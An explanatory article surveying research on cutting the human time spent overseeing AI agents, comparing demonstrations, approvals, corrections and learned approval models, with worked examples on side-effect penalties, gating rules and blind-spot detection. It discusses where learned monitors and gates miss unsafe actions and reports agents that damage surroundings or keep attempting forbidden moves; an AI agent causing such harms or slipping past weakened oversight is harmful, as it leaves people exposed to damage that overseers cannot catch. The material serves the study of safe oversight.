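# Reducing continuous human oversight of AI agents through demonstrations and learned approval

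## What does it cost to watch an agent continuously?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by choosing a series of actions, such as moving a robot arm, editing a file or placing an order. Its designers cannot foresee every harm those actions might do. The most direct safeguard is continuous oversight, in which a person watches the agent, ready to judge or stop each action. That person can do little else while the agent runs.

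Researchers have developed two ways to replace much of the watching. A person can demonstrate the task in advance while the agent records the states and actions. Or the person can judge a limited number of the agent's actions, and a program called a learned approval model can learn from those judgements to predict which other actions the person would accept. Both approaches save human time, but people spend time on oversight in several ways, and a method that reduces one may not reduce another.

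### A robot, a box and a rug

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a robot that has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. The robot plans with a task model, which covers where each move leads and how long it takes. The designers left the room's rug out of this model because it doesn't affect the robot's speed. The shortest route crosses the rug, so the robot dirties it.

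The dirt is a side effect, meaning an undesired result of the agent's action that its task model leaves out. The robot did not malfunction, since it chose the best route its task model allows. More careful design would prevent some side effects, but *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives three reasons why designers will keep missing others. The effects are hard to list beforehand, agents end up working in places unlike the ones where they were tested, and people differ in what bothers them. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner seized the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem discovered only after such machines were in use in Asia.

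A state describes the robot's situation at one moment. In the box-pushing experiments, it consists of the robot's position on a 15-by-15 grid, whether the robot is pushing the box, and the type of surface beneath it. An action is a single thing the robot can do, such as moving one square, and a policy assigns an action to every state. A reward is a number that scores how well an action serves the task. Every move takes one unit of time, so the policy with the highest total reward is the fastest one. A penalty is a separate number that scores the side effect. Saisubramanian and colleagues set it at 10 for pushing the box over a surface where the damage is severe, 5 where it is mild and 0 elsewhere. The robot is not told these penalties at the start and has to learn them.

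A person can teach the robot in several ways:

- Under random queries, the person states the exact penalty for a state and action that the agent has drawn at random.
- Under action approval, the person says yes or no to a single action in a given state.
- Under corrections, the person watches the robot work, stops an unacceptable action and supplies an acceptable one.
- Under demonstrations, the person pushes the box from start to goal, going round the rug, while the robot records the route.

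These formats require different things of the person. The Gradient's *How to Train your Decision-Making AIs* compares a trainer who gives feedback to a sports coach, who can judge a performance without being able to match it. A demonstrator has to be able to do the task. But Saisubramanian and colleagues observe that demonstrations remove the need for constant supervision, while random queries, approvals and corrections all require it. This is plainly true of corrections, which are impossible without watching, but less clear for random queries and approvals. A person could answer questions about randomly drawn actions at a desk, with the robot switched off, although there would be many questions and it is awkward to judge an action out of context.

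Demonstrations also take time, but the amount is easy to bound. A trip between opposite corners of the grid takes 28 moves, so at five seconds a move, ten such demonstrations would take a person about 23 minutes. The robot would then have examples only from the squares the person crossed.

### Queries, minutes and interruptions

If a person needs five seconds to judge each of an agent's actions, judging 10,000 actions takes 50,000 seconds, or nearly 14 hours. Five seconds is realistic for a simple judgement. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors took an average of three to five seconds to compare two short video clips of an agent's behaviour.

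Now suppose that the person steps in only ten times. A log of the run would show just ten corrections, but the person would still have spent nearly 14 hours watching, because nobody could tell in advance which ten actions would need correcting. A low number of interventions can therefore hide many hours of attention.

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) calculates the human time needed for oversight in a real experiment. A person watched an agent learn the video game Pong and blocked every move that would have taken its paddle into a forbidden zone near the bottom of the screen. The paper calls such a move a catastrophe, meaning an action the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances. The researchers wanted enough examples to train a program to take over the blocking. Multiplying the seconds per observation (0.8), the observations per catastrophe (166)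 and the catastrophes needed as examples (120) gives a little over four hours of human time.

The figure of 166 observations per catastrophe was low only because the agent was a beginner and kept heading for the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to stay away, about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. Collecting 120 examples from an agent that careful would take 110 days. The person would intervene the same number of times but watch for about 600 times as long, so catching each mistake takes more of the person's time as the agent improves.

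*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) notes that training a robot with human help usually requires a skilled operator who monitors it continuously. The paper's system hands routine rescues to automatic controllers. Across five manipulation tasks, a person controlled the robot for 0.77% of steps, compared with 54.03% under an established method in which an operator makes the corrections. On the longest task, which involved moving a ring, training took 131 minutes and the human share was 0.30%, or roughly 24 seconds. Human override stayed in place as a safety layer, though, and most takeovers came early, when the robot could still wander into unsafe states that someone had to notice. The 0.77% counts only the steps in which a person steered the robot and excludes any time spent standing by.

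A person who isn't watching the agent can do other work, but each call from the agent interrupts it. In *LazyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) express this burden as B = L · C + D for a robot that can ask a person to take the controls. C is the number of switches between robot and human control, L is the time lost in each switch, measured in actions, and D is the number of actions the person performs. Each takeover involves two switches, so if the person performs twenty actions in total, the burden is 20L + 20 when they are spread over ten takeovers and 4L + 20 when they are spread over two. If a switch takes as long as 30 actions, because the person has to put down other work and walk over to the robot, the totals are 620 and 140.

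Applying the formula to the run of 10,000 actions gives the following figures, on the assumption that each switch takes two minutes.

| Arrangement | Judgements or corrections recorded | Time spent watching or judging | Separate sessions | Total human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 10,000 | 13 h 53 min | 1 | 13 h 57 min |
| Watch everything, correct ten actions | 10 | 13 h 53 min | 1 | 13 h 57 min |
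| Answer 100 calls, one at a time | 100 | 8 min | 100 | 6 h 48 min |
| Answer the same 100 questions together | 100 | 8 min | 1 | 12 min |

An agent that asks a person about only about 1% of its actions saves roughly half the work of watching it, if each question is a separate call. Each call takes 245 seconds, five for the judgement and the rest for switching tasks. At 205 calls, the person would spend about as much time as watching the whole run. The two minutes allowed for each switch is an assumption, and someone already at the right screen would lose far less time. But the total depends heavily on switching time, which a count of queries leaves out.

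Answering the questions together nearly removes the burden on the person, but the agent has to wait or find something else to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of several agents that share one person. The model has separate penalties for each notification, which interrupts the person; each answer, which takes the person's time; and each period in which a task remains unfinished. An agent may keep searching old records while its question waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer, in which case the person has been interrupted without answering anything.

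When several agents share one person, each agent's delay also depends on the others. Wang and colleagues give the example of two coding agents that stop at the same moment with a question. One question is which time zone defines a business day in a sales report, and the other is whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both are quick to answer, but one agent has to wait while the person answers the other.

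The same number of questions can take different amounts of effort to answer. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) counts each question as one unit of burden, then adds up to one more unit if it is hard to read and up to another if it was not worth asking, for instance because the agent could have looked up the answer. When people compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions, their judgements of which took more effort matched this score 75% of the time, excluding ties. A query budget, which usually caps the number of questions, therefore controls only part of the burden.

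### Letting a model take over the judgements

The central idea behind the alternatives to continuous oversight is to collect human judgements for a while, train a model to generalise from them, and then consult the person only on cases the model cannot handle.

Most of the reduction in human effort comes from generalisation. The room in the box-pushing example has 225 squares, and a person could in principle judge the robot's actions on every one. Saisubramanian and colleagues instead train a model to predict the penalty from two features, whether the robot is pushing the box and what type of surface it is on. With three types of surface there are only six combinations, so a few judgements about pushing the box across the rug apply to every rug square in the room. The robot then plans again with the predicted penalty included, and goes round the rug if the detour stays within a limit on lost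 time. This works only if the robot can tell a rug from bare floor. If its description of the state omits the surface, the person will approve an action in some cases and reject it in others that look identical to the robot, and the model can't learn to distinguish them.

Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play video games and control simulated robots. People compared clips covering less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and a model trained on their answers supplied the reward for the rest. The comparisons took people between 30 minutes and five hours per experiment. Saunders and colleagues trained a program to imitate a person's decisions to block an agent's actions. The person first watched every frame for about four and a half hours, and the game had to be slowed down so that they could keep up. The program then took over, and the game ran at its usual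 speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Calling the person back requires a gate, the rule that decides whether the agent acts alone or asks for help. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes human-gated training, in which the person monitors the whole process and decides when to step in, from robot-gated training, in which the agent decides when to ask and the person is free until then. The paper's robot-gated method still begins with a human-gated phase, in which the person oversees a number of complete runs, because the gate has to learn from examples when a person would intervene.

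A person who has stopped watching cannot catch what the gate misses. Saunders and colleagues conclude that where even one catastrophe is unacceptable, whenever a new kind of catastrophe is possible, the gate must either block the action or make sure a human is overseeing it. They suggest that the system could do this without keeping anyone on standby by blocking any action that might lead to an unfamiliar situation and sending it to a person to judge later. This delays the action, so it works only if the task can wait.

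### Oversight during learning and after deployment

How long an agent must be watched depends on how long it keeps learning. An agent that learns by trial and error has to try a bad action, or a similar one, before it can learn to avoid it, so oversight has to begin with the first action. It also isn't safe to stop watching once the agent performs well. After the Pong agent of Saunders and colleagues had mastered the game, it still attempted the forbidden move about once in a hundred games. The attempts stopped only when the researchers turned off both learning and the randomness in the agent's choices. As long as learning continued, a person or a model had to be ready to block the move.

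During deployment, when the agent works for real users, its policy may now be stable, but its surroundings are new and the need for oversight has no natural end. The box-pushing robot falls between training and deployment. It can already do its task when it arrives in the room, but only there does it learn that someone cares about the rug.

For people overseeing software agents already in use, interruptions can matter more than the total time spent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A typical session has about four turns, and each user prompt sets off around ten actions on average, sometimes more than a hundred. Judging all of the roughly 40 actions in a session at five seconds each would take just over three minutes, but the user would have to respond more than 40 times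 instead of four. By default, Claude Code asks for approval only before it runs commands or modifies files. Even so, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who, after enough of these requests, stop paying close attention to what they approve.

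## How do random queries, approvals, corrections and demonstrations compare?

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, who devised the box-pushing task, used it to test all four formats in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020). They found that each format biases what the agent learns about side effects in a different way. A longer version of the study (Saisubramanian et al., 2022) explains where those biases come from.

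The agent in this study starts with a good plan for its task but no knowledge of side effects. Each side effect appears immediately after the action that causes it and occurs every time the agent takes that action in that state. The side effects are undesirable but not dangerous, such as dirt on a rug.

### Turning answers into penalties

The agent first needs to turn human feedback into penalties for particular actions in particular states. When answering a random query, the person states the exact penalty. The other formats reveal only whether an action is acceptable, so the agent gives acceptable actions a penalty of 0 and unacceptable actions a fixed penalty, k. The researchers set k to 10, the largest penalty in the problem.

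Under action approval, the agent picks state-action pairs at random, as it does for random queries, and never asks about the same pair twice. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested a strict judge and a lenient one. The strict judge rejects every action that causes a side effect, so mild and severe damage both receive a label of 10. The lenient judge rejects only severe damage, so mild damage receives a label of 0.

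With corrections, the agent follows its original plan and labels an action 0 if the person allows it. If the person stops the agent and supplies a different action, the agent labels the supplied action 0 and every other action in that state 10. If every possible action does some damage, the person supplies the least harmful one.

When learning from demonstrations, the agent compares the person's action in each recorded state with the action its own plan assigns there. The plan covers even states off the agent's intended route. If the two actions match, the agent labels the action 0. If they differ, it labels its own action 10. The researchers call this method demo-action mismatch. The agent uses the recordings to find out which of its own actions might do damage, not to copy the demonstrator.

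Suppose the robot has pushed the box to the western edge of a rug. It plans to continue east over the rug, which would do mild damage, with a penalty of 5. Moving north, south or west would keep the box on bare floor. For simplicity, the penalty applies to the move that takes the box onto the rug.

| Source of the label | East, onto the rug | North | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True penalty | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
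| Random query about east | 5 | none | none | none |
| Strict approval, asked about east | 10 | none | none | none |
| Lenient approval, asked about east | 0 | none | none | none |
| Correction from east to north | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Demonstration that goes north | 10 | none | none | none |

Only the random query gives the right penalty for moving east. Strict approval doubles it and lenient approval removes it. The correction produces four labels from one intervention, but the labels for south and west are wrong because both moves are harmless. The demonstration produces one label, for the action the robot had planned. In their discussion of bias, Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a broader assumption, that every action other than the demonstrated one is unacceptable. This assumption would add the same two errors to the last row.

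An agent can draw a more cautious conclusion from a correction. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) treats a correction as a comparison between what the person did and what the robot was about to do. In the rug example, the robot would learn that north is better than east, but would learn nothing about south or west. Wang tested this on 876 corrections from 120 people. Comparing each corrected movement with the one it replaced was particularly effective for inferring the person's goal. A model trained on the robot's behaviour before the person stepped in was also good at predicting corrections.

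### From labels to a new plan

The agent trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to extend its labels to other states. Each tree sorts the labelled examples by their features, for instance by whether the robot was pushing the box and then by the type of surface. The forest averages the trees' predictions.

Generalising from a few labels also spreads their errors. Suppose demonstrations lead the agent to label thirty moves over bare floor as 0 and ten equally harmless ones as 10. The forest will then predict a penalty of about 2.5 for pushing the box over bare floor anywhere in the room.

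When the agent plans again, it prioritizes the task over avoiding side effects, but it may give up some task performance to reduce them, up to a limit called the slack (δ). It doesn't add the two objectives together, partly because they may have different units, such as the time taken to push a box and the cost of cleaning a rug. In an example from Saisubramanian's *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, the lowest possible cost of the task is 10 and the slack is 5, so the agent may use any plan with a cost between 10 and 15.

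Once the agent knows which actions do damage, it can calculate the smallest slack that lets it avoid them all. It finds the best plan for the task, then the best plan without any damaging actions. The slack it needs is how much worse the second plan does on the task. If every plan includes a damaging action, the side effects are unavoidable and the user has to choose a slack.

Many users might prefer a slack smaller than the one needed to avoid all damage. In an example from Saisubramanian and colleagues, an agent avoids all side effects with a slack of 50% of the task's expected value. With half that slack, it would incur a penalty of only three units.

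To keep the total loss within δ, the planner limits the loss at each step. Let Q(s, a) be the expected task reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then does the task as well as it can. The action stays available if

max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)δ

where the maximum covers every action a′ in that state. The discount factor, γ, is a number below 1 by which the planner multiplies a reward for each step of delay. It is 0.95 in these experiments. From the actions that remain, the planner builds the policy with the lowest predicted penalty.

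Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib introduce the rule in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* and prove that it keeps the total loss within δ. In the worst case, the agent uses its full allowance at every step, and the discounted losses add up to (1 − γ)δ × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ.

This worst-case guarantee makes the rule very strict. Suppose the robot is 28 moves from its goal and a step to one side would add two moves. The detour reduces the discounted reward by about 0.46, but the rule allows it only if δ is at least 9.3, twenty times as much. This is because the rule reserves the same allowance for every later step, whether or not the robot will need it. An agent that applied the rule literally, with only the minimum slack, could not take the detour that the slack is meant to allow. Wray and colleagues note that planners can relax the limit in practice.

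Saisubramanian describes a survey about a robot vacuum cleaner that sprays the wall and a self-driving car that gives a bumpy ride or brakes harshly, with 183 valid responses for each. Respondents were generally willing to accept slower performance, such as a longer route, and to tolerate mild to moderate side effects. The survey didn't cover dangerous side effects, and Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding those might have to take priority over the task.

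### Results in box-pushing and driving

The researchers tested the formats on box-pushing and on a simulated driving task, both on 15-by-15 grids. The car must travel from a start to a goal, and each move costs 2 at low speed and 1 at high speed. Driving through a puddle at high speed splashes water, which incurs a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian is nearby and 5 otherwise. The car can always avoid splashing by slowing down.

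Each task had five versions with different layouts, and the researchers averaged the results over 100 trials. They compared each format with an agent that asked nothing and an agent that knew every penalty in advance. The largest budget was 7,000 queries, which would take a person nearly ten hours to answer at five seconds each. All the feedback came from a simulated oracle, though, which is a program that stands in for the human.

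Corrections needed the fewest samples. Each correction labels every action in a state and always concerns something the robot was about to do. But a count of samples leaves out the time spent watching, so a fairer comparison would measure human time. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) measures human time for two other kinds of feedback, simple labels and comparisons between examples of behaviour. Labels take less time per query, but after 20 minutes of human feedback, the agents that learned from comparisons performed considerably better.

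Random queries and strict approval both greatly reduced side effects after 500 samples. Answering that many takes about 42 minutes at five seconds each. The strict approval result matters more in practice because people can rarely state an exact penalty for a randomly chosen action, and a yes or no is much easier to give. Yes-or-no answers were enough for a large improvement where the agent could find a harmless route.

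Lenient approval worked less well. The agent receives the same label for mild damage as for no damage, so it has no reason to avoid a mildly harmful surface. More queries can't solve this because the judge will keep approving the same actions.

Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but a larger feedback budget did not always reduce side effects further. Saisubramanian and colleagues give several reasons. The demonstrations contain too few examples of harmful actions and no information about states the demonstrator didn't visit. The labels don't distinguish mild from severe damage. The demonstrator's route may also take longer than the slack allows, so the agent may be unable to follow it even if it has learned the right penalties.

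The ranking changed in box-pushing grids where side effects were unavoidable because every route crossed a surface the box would damage. The slack was 15% of the task's expected cost. Strict approval did worse in these grids because it gives mild and severe damage the same label, and the robot's best option was to cross the surface that would be damaged less. Demonstrations matched the other methods, possibly because a demonstrator with no harmless route has to cross a damaging surface, so the recordings include states that were missing before.

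The study also tested agents that learned without human answers, by trying actions in a simulator and receiving the penalty for each. The agents chose random actions 10%, 50% or 90% of the time and otherwise followed their original plan. All three versions learned about the side effects in a reasonable number of runs. However, a designer still has to put the penalties into the simulator, and may get them wrong or leave one out.

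### Which states each format covers

Random queries and approvals draw each example independently from the whole set of states and actions. Corrections and demonstrations follow a route, so each example comes from a state close to the previous one. The examples therefore over-represent some situations and leave others out, which is called sampling bias.

Saisubramanian and colleagues mapped where the driving agent's examples came from after 7,000 queries. The formats that sampled at random covered more of the states, which the researchers say partly explains their better performance. The agents that learned in a simulator had the narrowest coverage, mostly near their planned route, but they still learned to avoid most of the damage. States near that route are often the ones that matter for completing the task.

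This helps explain why corrections and demonstrations perform so differently even though both follow a route. A correction concerns a state that the agent reaches by following its own plan, while a demonstration follows the person's route, which may be far from the places where the agent would do damage. Suppose a demonstrator avoids a rug by passing well to the north. After learning from the recording, the robot may pass to the south instead, over a polished wooden floor that scratches easily. No demonstration crossed that floor, so the robot has no label for it. Another patch of the same rug would be much less of a problem, because the random forest can apply what it has learned about rugs.

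How an agent selects its questions also matters within a single format. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* describes a team of robots whose boxes make a loud noise when neighbouring robots push them at the same time. A person approves or rejects the robots' combined actions. The system can choose those actions at random, which avoids sampling bias, or take them from simulated runs. With simulated runs, the system needs fewer answers because the questions concern states the robots visit, but the examples are not independent of one another. A person could also judge simulated runs later, without watching robots at work.

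There is also a mathematical limit on what demonstrations and corrections can reveal. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares them with having a person rank two complete routes. It models a reward as a set of weights on features, such as travel time and contact with the rug, and identifies the weights consistent with the person's feedback. A demonstration shows that the chosen route is at least as good as every other route from the same starting state. A correction compares two routes that also share a starting state.

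Rankings can also compare routes that start in different places. For example, a person could rank a long, clean route from one corner above a short, dirty route from another. The paper proves that these rankings leave fewer possible sets of weights than either demonstrations or corrections. This result concerns the most that each format can reveal, and a person with limited time may supply only a small part of that information.

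### What demonstrations save and what they miss

Saisubramanian and colleagues consider demonstrations the only format of the four that doesn't require constant supervision. They also think demonstrating a task is easier than correcting or supervising an agent.

More recent experiments with people cast doubt on the claim about ease. In *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026), thirty people taught a robot arm to deliver objects without hitting obstacles, and rated the workload of each feedback format on a scale from 1 to 7. Approval, in which people watched a short simulation and clicked yes or no, was the least demanding, at 2.11. Demo-action mismatch, in which they took hold of the arm and moved it to a safe position, was the most demanding, at 2.62. The difference between these two formats was the only statistically significant one.

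Physical effort can differ much more. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), twelve people who corrected a robot by moving it by hand rated the physical demand at 31.7 on average. A separate group of twelve, who answered questions about which behaviour they preferred, rated it at 3.8 on average.

Neither experiment directly tests the argument about supervision. The people guiding the arm responded to the robot's requests one state at a time, so they had to be present while it learned, whereas someone who records complete demonstrations in advance can leave. The ratings suggest that each example takes more effort, but that is different from having to stay and watch. Demonstrating may also be easier with a cursor on a grid than with a heavy arm.

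Demonstrations require less supervision than approvals, but they are a less accurate guide to which actions are unacceptable. When a person rejects an action, the agent knows that they considered it and found it unacceptable. If the person just does something different in a demonstration, they may have been avoiding damage or choosing between two equally good options, and the agent can't tell which.

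Equally good options are very common on a grid. An empty 15-by-15 grid has about 40 million 28-move routes between opposite corners. The agent plans one of them, and the demonstrator will probably choose another. Each time their moves differ, the agent labels its own move as harmful, even though the room contains nothing to damage. A person could remove these errors by approving or rejecting each mismatch, but they would then be answering questions again.

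Extra demonstrations help with some of these problems. A second demonstrator who takes another route will visit new states and may agree with the robot in places where the first did not. If the forest receives labels of 10 and 0 for the same kind of move, it predicts a penalty between them, which weakens the false alarm. But if every demonstrator keeps well away from the rug, more recordings will add no information about it.

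### When the state description omits the rug

All four formats depend on the assumption that side effects correlate with features the agent's model already includes. *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) states this assumption explicitly.

The 2022 study tested what happens when this assumption fails. In box-pushing, it removed the surface type, so the penalty model could use only whether the robot was pushing the box. In driving, it removed puddles and pedestrians, leaving only the car's speed. The agents became worse at avoiding side effects in both tasks.

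More human answers can't fix this. Suppose a fifth of the box-pushing actions in the training data dirty the rug, with a penalty of 10, and the rest do no damage. Without information about the surface, the model predicts the average penalty, 2, for every push. All squares then appear equally harmful, so the route with the lowest predicted penalty is the shortest one, which goes over the rug. Collecting ten times as many labels would only make the model's estimate of that average more precise.

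The driving agent has a slightly better option. It can learn that high speed sometimes causes damage, but not where, so it can reduce splashing only by driving slowly in dry places too. Each slow move costs twice as much as a fast one, and the agent may not have enough slack for many of them.

Where the agent can't learn the difference, a person may be able to change its surroundings instead, which Saisubramanian and colleagues call environment shaping. In box-pushing, the possible changes included covering the rug with a protective sheet, removing the rug, or moving a vase out of the way. The robot in this experiment had no information about the surface and was not allowed to take a longer route. Learning from 500 items of feedback failed to prevent the damage, but a simulated helper that saw five or fewer of the robot's planned runs could choose a change that prevented it. The helper had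 to know what counted as damage and be free to rearrange the room.

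## Does asking for approval improve what is learned from demonstrations?

Some mismatches between an agent's plan and a demonstration are harmless. A person can identify these afterwards by saying whether each of the agent's actions would have been acceptable. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) tested this in two video games. When the person objected only to serious mistakes, asking for approval made the agent perform worse, and in one game it did worse than an agent that never called for help.

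### Situations the agent can't tell apart

The agents in this study trained in a simulator that left out part of the real world. MIT CSAIL's account of the study, *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”*, gives the example of a self-driving car that can't distinguish an ambulance from a large white car. When the ambulance turns on its siren, the car keeps driving instead of pulling over.

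As with the robot that had no information about the rug, more training wouldn't solve this, because the car's policy assigns one action to both vehicles. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore leave the policy unchanged and train a second model to predict the states in which the policy might fail. In those states, the agent asks for the right action and takes it.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that an agent needs to ask before it acts in ambiguous situations. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions, 1,000 of them are ambiguous, and even the best guess in an ambiguous case is wrong at least 20% of the time. If the agent never asks, it will make at least 200 errors on average. Each well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the chance of error, so three questions per ambiguous decision limit the expected errors to 125, but the person would have to answer 3,000 questions.

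The agent doesn't know in advance which states are ambiguous, so it has to learn to recognise its blind spots. Let s be a state as the agent sees it, and π(s) the action its policy assigns there. Several real situations, r, may look like s. The function A(r, a) is 0 if action a is acceptable in situation r and 1 if it is unacceptable. The state s is a blind spot if

A(r, π(s)) = 1 for at least one real situation r that looks like s.

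Under this definition, one ambulance among a thousand white cars is enough to make "large white vehicle alongside" a blind spot. As with side effects, the agent can generalise only if blind spots correlate with something it can observe, such as a vehicle's size or colour.

### Two kinds of misleading label

The agent's evidence consists of labels that mark its action in a state as acceptable or unacceptable. These labels can mislead it in two ways.

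The researchers call contradictory labels state representation noise when they arise because different situations look alike. The car may receive nine acceptable labels beside white cars and one unacceptable label beside an ambulance, all for what it sees as the same state. If a person has judged the action directly, one unacceptable label proves that the state is a blind spot, but no number of acceptable labels can prove that it is safe. If one large white vehicle in ten is an ambulance, the first ten labels have a 35% chance of all being acceptable. It takes 29 labels to bring that chance below 5%.

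They call false alarms from harmless mismatches "action mismatch noise." Because of this noise, an "unacceptable" label from a demonstration is not enough by itself to show that an action is unacceptable.

The study compared five kinds of feedback, which differ in where the states come from and how the agent gets its labels.

| Feedback | Source of the states | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Random states, judged | Random draw | A judgement of the agent's action |
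| Random states, compared | Random draw | Whether the agent's action matches the oracle's |
| Demonstrations alone | The demonstrator's route | Whether the two actions match |
| Demonstrations with approval | The demonstrator's route | The same comparison, then a judgement of each mismatch |
| Corrections | The agent's route, with interventions | A judgement of the agent's action |

Demonstrations with approval have labels as accurate as those from corrections, so any difference in results should come mainly from the states each method covers.

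### Combining contradictory labels

The simplest way to combine labels is a majority vote, but this fails when danger is rare. MIT CSAIL points out that a state where the agent acted correctly nine times out of ten would count as safe.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead use the Dawid-Skene algorithm, a method from the 1970s for combining answers from people of unknown reliability. It estimates a confusion matrix for each person, a table of how often they give each answer when a particular answer is true (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, 2024). The blind-spot study uses repeated labels for the same state in place of answers from different people, and estimates one confusion matrix for all the labels.

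For a state with n labels, of which u are unacceptable, the algorithm starts with u/n as the probability, p, that the state is a blind spot. It then repeats two steps:

1. It estimates three rates from the current probabilities. The share of blind spots, α, is the average of p over all states. The rate of unacceptable labels in blind spots, b, weights each state's labels by p, and the corresponding rate in safe states, c, weights them by 1 − p.
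2. It updates the probability for each state by comparing how well the two explanations fit its labels:

B = α · bᵘ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵘ

S = (1 − α) · cᵘ · (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ᵘ

new p = B / (B + S)

In an example with four states and ten labels per state, three states have only acceptable labels. The fourth, with a large white vehicle alongside, has six acceptable and four unacceptable labels. In the first round, α is 0.1, b is 0.4 and c is about 0.067. For the fourth state, B is about ten times as large as S, so its probability rises from 40% to 91%.

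| State | Majority vote | Starting probability | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three states with no unacceptable labels | Safe | 0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Large white vehicle alongside | Safe | 40% | 91% | Over 99.9% |

A rarer danger requires more labels. If the fourth state had only one unacceptable label in ten, its probability would fall from 10% to 5% in the first round. If every state had a hundred labels and the fourth had ten unacceptable ones, its probability would rise to 97%.

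When a person has judged every action directly, the researchers set c to zero, because a safe state can't receive an unacceptable label. A single unacceptable label then makes it certain that the state is a blind spot. They can't set c to zero when they have only demonstrations, and the algorithm has no other way to identify a harmless mismatch. In the example, the calculation would be the same if the four mismatches had come from a demonstrator who simply preferred another lane.

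The algorithm also assumes that every blind spot produces unacceptable labels at the same rate, but ambulances might be common near a hospital and rare on a country road. The algorithm still did much better than a majority vote on randomly drawn states in the first game, but no better on demonstrations with a lenient judge.

### From labels to calls for help

As in the box-pushing study, the agent then trains a random forest to predict which other states are blind spots. If only 70 of 700 training states are blind spots, a forest could be right 90% of the time by predicting that every state is safe. The researchers therefore oversample the blind spots, in this example by using each one nine times, so that there are 630 examples of each kind.

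Oversampling makes the forest overestimate how common blind spots are, so the researchers adjust the threshold above which the agent asks for help. They hold back 30% of the data, then choose the threshold at which the share of these states flagged matches the Dawid-Skene algorithm's estimate of how common blind spots are. If the estimate is 10% and there are 300 held-back states, the threshold should flag 30. If the estimate is too low, the agent will ask too rarely, even if the forest is good at ranking states by risk.

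### Results in two games

In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle beneath falling fruit. The simulator contains only good fruit and gives a higher reward the closer the paddle is to the fruit. In the version that stands in for the real world, some fruit on the right of the screen is bad, but the agent can't tell it from good fruit. The agent loses 100 points when the paddle is directly beneath bad fruit.

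In FlappyBird, the agent steers a bird through gaps between pipes. The simulator rewards it for flying high before it swoops down. In the real-world version, some pipes are copper and others are steel. The agent can't tell them apart, but it loses 100 points for flying high near a copper one.

A simulated oracle gave all the feedback. The strict oracle accepted only the best action. The lenient oracle ranked all possible mistakes by how much reward they would lose, then rejected only the worst 5% in Catcher and the worst 30% in FlappyBird.

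The researchers measured how well the agents identified blind spots by their F1 score, 2PR / (P + R). Precision, P, is the share of flagged states that are blind spots, and recall, R, is the share of blind spots that the agent flags. A perfect agent scores 1. These are the results in Catcher, where "seen" states are those that appeared in the feedback.

| Feedback | Strict, seen | Strict, unseen | Lenient, seen | Lenient, unseen |
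|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random states, judged | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| Random states, compared | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations alone | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
| Demonstrations with approval | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |
| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

Harmless mismatches did little to lower scores when the states were drawn at random. The agents that only compared actions scored at least as well as those that received direct judgements, except on unseen states with the strict oracle, where they scored 0.001 lower. Scores fell much further when the states followed a route. With the lenient oracle, asking for approval again lowered the demonstration scores, even though it removed every incorrect "unacceptable" label.

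The FlappyBird scores are from agents that used their predictions to decide when to ask for help. The "gap closed" is their improvement over never asking, as a share of the improvement from always asking.

| Agent | Strict: reward | Strict: queries | Strict: gap closed | Lenient: reward | Lenient: queries | Lenient: gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 12.69 | 100% | 100% | 12.66 | 100% | 100% |
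| Corrections | −147.21 | 21% | 52% | −125.44 | 14% | 58% |
| Demonstrations alone | −197.84 | 20% | 36% | −186.46 | 23% | 39% |
| Demonstrations with approval | −151.15 | 25% | 51% | −373.46 | 5% | −17% |
| Never asks | −318.77 | 0% | 0% | −316.17 | 0% | 0% |

With the strict oracle, the agent did better with approval than with demonstrations alone. The reason is not obvious, because an oracle that accepts only the best action will reject nearly every mismatch, leaving the labels almost unchanged. Approval does mark these labels as reliable, which may help. The difference could also be due to chance, and the Catcher scores showed no such benefit.

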